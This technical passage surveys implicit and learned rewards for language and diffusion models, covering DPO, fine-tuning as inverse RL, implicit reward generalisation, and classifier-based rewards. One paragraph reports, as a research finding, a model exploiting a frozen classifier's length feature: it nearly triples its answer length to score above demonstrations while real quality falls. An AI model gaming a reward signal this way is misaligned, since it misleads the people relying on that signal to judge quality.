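The first term is the *implicit reward*. The method, DPO for short, assumes that people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Both rewards contain the same α log Z(x), so the probability becomes

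σ(α log [π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − α log [π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)])

Training adjusts π to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula, without a separate reward model. IRL infers a reward from a fixed policy, whereas DPO changes the policy until its implicit reward fits the comparisons.

Comparisons also set the scale of the reward, which demonstrations cannot do. If people prefer one answer to another 73 percent of the time, its reward is 1 higher than the other's. With α = 0.1, the log ratios must differ by 10, so training must raise the odds of the better answer over the worse one about 22,000-fold.

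### Answers to different prompts

The normaliser cancels only when both answers respond to the same prompt. Suppose the reference model gives each of two answers half the time, for each of two prompts, and α = 1:

| Prompt | Answer | Reward | Trained model's probability | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 3 | 88.1% | 0.57 |
| First | B | 1 | 11.9% | −1.43 |
| Second | C | 0 | 98.2% | 0.68 |
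| Second | D | −4 | 1.8% | −3.32 |

Within each prompt, the log ratios differ by 2 and 4, as the rewards do. Between prompts, C's log ratio makes it look slightly better than A, although its reward is 3 lower. This is because the log ratio measures how much better an answer is than the reference model's usual answers to the same prompt, and C's alternative is very bad. If the reference model already gives an answer half the time, that answer's log ratio cannot exceed log 2 ≈ 0.69, however good the answer is.

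*Direct Preference Optimization* proves that two rewards predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy if they differ only by an offset that depends on the prompt. The offset therefore doesn't affect training or the choice of the best answer to a single question. It does matter when someone sorts a whole dataset by implicit reward and keeps the top tenth, because the order depends partly on each prompt's offset. Knowing the true reward of one answer to each prompt, such as a refusal worth zero, would determine the offsets, as an anchor action does in GenPQR.

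### Credit for single tokens

The log ratio of an answer is a sum over its tokens. Rafailov and colleagues show that each term satisfies

α log [π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = r(s,a) + V(s') − V(s)

which is the token's reward plus potential shaping. Suppose an answer has two tokens, the reference model chooses between "right" and "wrong" evenly at each step, and only the answer "right, right" earns a reward, of 2. With α = 1, the terms are:

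| Token | Reward | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|
| First token right | 0 | 0.48 |
| First token wrong | 0 | −0.95 |
| Second token right, after a right one | 2 | 0.57 |
| Second token wrong, after a right one | 0 | −1.43 |
| Either second token, after a wrong one | 0 | 0 |

The first wrong token has a negative score because it rules out the reward, and the tokens after it score zero because they can no longer change the result. These scores are more useful for finding the mistake in an answer than the true reward, which is zero everywhere except at the end. But the same log ratios would also fit an expert who dislikes the first wrong token for its own sake.

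Rafailov and colleagues prove that, in text, every reward corresponds to exactly one set of soft action values Q. Any language model is therefore optimal for some reward, although that reward may be erratic. They also find that beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial answers and extends them, gives better answers than ordinary sampling from a DPO model. Their theory explains this result, because searching for a probable answer under such a model is equivalent to searching for one with a high reward.

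### Fine-tuning as inverse reinforcement learning

DPO needs comparisons, but IRL starts from demonstrations. Language models usually learn from demonstrations by *supervised fine-tuning*, which raises the probability of each demonstrated token and is the text version of behaviour cloning. Li and colleagues prove that it is also a special case of inverse soft Q-learning, an IRL method that looks for the action values Q that maximise the demonstrations' average of

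Σ [Q(s_t,a_t) − V(s_{t+1})] − V(s₀)

Adding and subtracting V(s_t) at each step turns this into Σ [Q(s_t,a_t) − V(s_t)], because the other values cancel and a finished answer has a value of zero. Q − V is log π, so the objective is the log probability of the demonstrations, which fine-tuning already maximises.

The equivalence does not show that the model has learned what the demonstrators wanted, since log π is a valid reward for any model. Li and colleagues also prove that the error in the reward is at most a constant times the error in the policy, but the proof assumes a strongly convex penalty on the reward, which plain fine-tuning lacks. Its target is also a reward at which the penalty has zero slope, and for a squared penalty that reward is zero whatever the expert did. The bound is therefore weak support for the rewards they later use.

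Those rewards compare the fine-tuned model with a checkpoint, a copy saved halfway through fine-tuning:

reward of a token = log π_final(a|s) − log π_halfway(a|s)

Besides offsetting the bias towards short answers, the checkpoint cancels what the model had learned by the halfway point, so the reward reflects only what changed afterwards. In one example, the model scores two solutions to a question in which overtime pays 1.2 times the normal rate. The incorrect solution multiplies by 2.2, and the wrong digit gets a low reward while most other tokens score about the same as before.

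Li and colleagues then train the model further on this reward. The model writes answers, and training raises or lowers each token's probability in proportion to the sum of the rewards from that token onwards. This sum contains the soft value of the current text, but that value is the same for every possible next token, so it does not affect the average update.

It may seem odd that a model can improve on a reward computed from its own probabilities. Suppose the training also penalises divergence from the fine-tuned model, with weight λ. The optimal probability of an answer is then proportional to

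π_final · (π_final/π_halfway)^(1/λ)

so training continues in the direction that the second half of fine-tuning took. If there are two answers, and fine-tuning raised the probability of one from 40 to 60 percent, λ = 1 would take it to 77 percent. The experiments used a weight of only 0.00001, so the small learning rate and the limits on each update probably restrained the model more than the penalty did.

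They tested the method on four base models with 100,000 demonstrations from Open-Orca, a dataset whose answers come largely from other language models. GPT-4o judged the results against the fine-tuned model on several benchmarks. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the win rates, with ties counting as half, were:

| Model | Full method | Whole reward given at the end | Value term kept | No checkpoint |
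|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 57.9% | 58.8% | 49.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.3% | 55.9% | 55.0% | 46.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.0% | 46.6% | 53.9% | 44.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 65.6% | 63.5% | 50.6% |

The checkpoint accounts for most of the gain. Without it, the extra training leaves two models performing about the same and makes the other two worse. Scoring each token separately matters much less, except for Mistral. On MT-Bench, which grades conversations from 1 to 10, the full method raised scores by 0.22 to 0.46 points.

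Win rates also depended on the choice of checkpoint, and peaked with one from about halfway through training. An earlier checkpoint makes the rewards large and noisy. A later one is so similar to the final model that the log ratio shrinks towards zero, as GAIL's does when the learner matches the expert.

These results show that the log ratio is a useful training signal. The experiments had no known reward to compare it with, so they cannot show that it is the demonstrators' reward.

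### Implicit rewards and new wordings

An optimal model's log ratio gives the correct reward difference between any two answers to a prompt. But in practice, training only adjusts the model on the answers in its data, and the implicit reward may be wrong for others. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin et al., 2025) compares implicit rewards with *explicit reward models*. An explicit model computes the reward as a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's internal representation of the whole answer. Both kinds can start from the same language model and train on the same comparisons with the same loss.

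Earlier work found that implicit rewards rank unfamiliar answers less accurately. Razin and colleagues prove that, to separate correct answers from incorrect ones by a margin δ, a model never has to raise the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of e^(δ/α), so a probability that starts out negligible can remain negligible. This refutes one proposed explanation for the lower accuracy, which was that raising an answer's implicit reward means making the model more likely to write it, and writing a correct answer can be harder than recognising one.

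They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips that visit every point of a network exactly once. A model with a billion parameters produced no correct cycles itself, but it learned to tell real cycles from false ones on new networks with 99.3 percent accuracy, compared with 98.0 percent for an explicit model.

Their own explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on particular tokens. When an explicit model learns that one answer is better than another, the rewards of other answers change according to how similar their representations are. Since these representations reflect meaning, a paraphrase of the better answer also gains reward. In an implicit model, the change also depends on whether the tokens match. Probabilities must sum to one, so making "yes" more likely can make "sure" less likely in the same position, even though they mean the same thing. For one-token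 answers and fixed representations, Razin and colleagues prove that training leaves an implicit model at 50 percent accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens, while an explicit model can rank them correctly.

In a controlled test, models were trained to prefer four sentences expressing agreement with a statement over four expressing disagreement. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original sentences perfectly. When the same opinions were reworded, the explicit models still scored 100 percent, but the implicit models scored about 2 percent. That is far below chance, which means the implicit models preferred the reworded disagreement.

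Larger tests used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often each kind of reward ranked the better answer higher:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
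| Mathematics | Another mathematics set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The gap between explicit and implicit rewards ranges from 47 percentage points in favour of explicit models to 10 in favour of implicit ones. Implicit rewards do worse when the subject stays the same but the wording changes. They do better on mathematics and code after training on chat, though Razin and colleagues do not settle why. Neither removing the reference model from the implicit reward nor training explicit models on the representations of intermediate tokens closed the gap.

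All of these models learned from comparisons, so the study does not directly test rewards computed from a model fine-tuned on demonstrations. Those rewards may have the same weakness, since they are also computed from token probabilities.

### A classifier with eight features

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) keeps the reward from depending on particular words by describing each answer with only eight numbers: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, the shares of five topics, and the length. A logistic classifier learns to tell demonstrations from the model's own answers using these features, their squares and their pairwise products. It has 44 weights, which a person can inspect. The best such classifier does no better than chance exactly when the demonstrations and the model's answers have the same averages for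 all 44 quantities, so the method extends Abbeel and Ng's feature matching to squares and products.

The reward is log D, the log of the classifier's probability that an answer is a demonstration. It ranks answers in the same order as the log ratio but shrinks the differences between the highest-ranked answers. An answer with D = 0.99 gets a reward only 0.10 higher than one with D = 0.9, although their log ratios differ by 2.40. Because the model receives the reward once per answer, log D does not penalise each extra token the way it penalises each extra step in a robot task.

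The demonstrations come from language models. GPT-5.1 answered 2,000 prompts twice, once for adults and once for children, and each audience has its own classifier. The adult classifier scored the demonstration higher than an answer from the model GPT-OSS-20B 83 percent of the time, and the children's classifier did so 91 percent of the time.

Ranking answers from the same model proved harder. Excluding ties, a judge preferred the classifier's top pick from 16 answers to a randomly chosen alternative 54 percent of the time for adults and 63 percent for children. The 95 percent interval for adults includes 50 percent. Wiliński and colleagues note that the 16 answers were often similar. A classifier also doesn't have to distinguish between the model's answers, except where one looks more like a demonstration.

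The classifier was more useful as a training reward. In these runs, Wiliński and colleagues kept refitting it to the model's latest answers. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the trained models with the originals. The win rates, again without ties, were:

| Training | Qwen, 4,000 demonstrations | Qwen, 500 demonstrations | Gemma, 4,000 demonstrations | Qwen, other prompts, 4,000 demonstrations |
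|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 79.0% | 57.9% | 50.1% | 56.1% |
| Learned reward only | 72.1% | 64.6% | 51.7% | 71.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then learned reward | 85.8% | 65.5% | 61.8% | 66.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then average of the two quality scores | 73.8% | n/a | 75.9% | n/a |

Adding the learned reward improved on fine-tuning alone in every column, so the demonstrations contained information that fine-tuning had not extracted. To check whether the learned weights matter, the last row uses the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores as the reward. The learned weights did much better than this average for Qwen but much worse for Gemma. Despite the gains after fine-tuning, the distance from the demonstrations on the eight features increased in these runs.

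An experiment with Qwen in which the classifier was not refitted reveals more about the reward itself. The frozen classifier gave length a positive weight for both audiences. During training, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the model's answers scored higher than the demonstrations in about 92 percent of pairs, but the win rate was 58.1 percent, well below that of fine-tuning alone. With refitting, answers stayed near 648 tokens.

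A classifier estimates a ratio only where it has samples, and the frozen one had to extrapolate to answers much longer than those it was trained on. Removing length from the features raised the frozen reward's win rate to 83.7 percent, close to the rate with refitting. A fixed reward can work here, but only after someone identifies the feature the model exploits. Wiliński and colleagues report a similar problem in VARL, a concurrent method from Damani and colleagues (2026). A classifier given whole stories relied on their length and made training unstable, while one given summarised features was more stable.

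### Ratios at each noise level

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and using a neural network, the *denoiser*, to remove it in many small steps. Many sequences of steps can lead to the same image, so its probability is hard to compute, unlike that of a text written token by token. A classifier can still estimate the ratio of two such probabilities at every level of noise.

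*Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applies this to the settings of the sampling process, which engineers usually tune by trial and error. The state is a partly denoised image x together with its noise level σ. An action changes how the next step works, for example by strengthening the influence of the image's label, injecting fresh noise or returning to an earlier noise level. There are no expert actions to copy. The expert's states are real images with the right amount of noise added, and a classifier that takes σ as an input learns to tell them from the sampler's images. Its logit estimates

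log [p_E(x|σ)/p_π(x|σ)]

The log ratio for the whole state also includes the log ratio of the time that the expert and the sampler spend at each noise level. Real images have no sampling schedule, so the expert's share of time at each level is a design choice.

The reward derived from this ratio depends on how the mismatch between the two distributions is measured. Here ρ is the expert's density divided by the sampler's. To reduce the sampler's divergence from the expert, the policy should maximise the sum of log ρ over the states it visits, up to a constant. To reduce the expert's divergence from the sampler, it should maximise the sum of ρ instead, which gives far more weight to states that the sampler neglects. In the experiments, using log ρ generally produced more realistic images and using ρ more varied ones.

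The learned settings roughly match hand-tuned ones. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard measure of image quality, compares statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. On CIFAR-10's small images, the best fixed strength for the label's influence gave an FID of 2.07, and a learned strength gave 2.02, with a standard deviation of 0.15 between runs. Combining two separately learned policies lowered the FID to 1.75, compared with 1.98 for the best hand-tuned sampler.

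The clearer gain is in computation. For 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet pictures, learning the settings took 161 quintillion operations, while a full search over three settings would have taken up to 2,869 quintillion. But returning to earlier noise levels made pictures of faces worse, raising the FID from 2.60 to 3.04.

Text diffusion models start from a sequence of blanks and fill in several tokens at a time. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra-Fast Language Generation via Discrete Diffusion Divergence Instruct*, train a fast student model to match a slow teacher. Both models generate complete texts, and the algorithm then blanks out some of the tokens again. A classifier learns to tell the student's texts from the teacher's at each level of blanking. The average of its logits over the blanks estimates log(student density/teacher density), the expert's log ratio with the sign reversed,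 which the student learns to minimize.

Blanking also addresses the problem of distributions that barely overlap. Two texts with every token blanked out are identical, and their differences appear gradually as fewer tokens are blanked, much like in the intermediate distributions of Rhodes and colleagues. Before each update, Zheng and colleagues subtract the batch's average reward and divide by its standard deviation. This removes any constant offset and makes the scale of the reward irrelevant. An offset that varies with the level of blanking would remain, because each batch mixes several levels.

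The student's *perplexity*, which measures how unlikely its text is under a language model, was 62.2 with 8 steps and 18.4 with 128. It matched or beat its teacher with up to 64 times less computation, and the entropy of its texts, a measure of their variety, was only about 1 percent lower.

Zheng and colleagues also use the reward after training, to guide the student as it generates text. But this reward measures only how the student still differs from its teacher. If the two matched exactly, the ratio would be 1 and the reward zero for every text. The image study doesn't define an explicit reward. Both methods use the log ratio to copy a distribution, so it doesn't matter that the log ratio is zero once the match is perfect.
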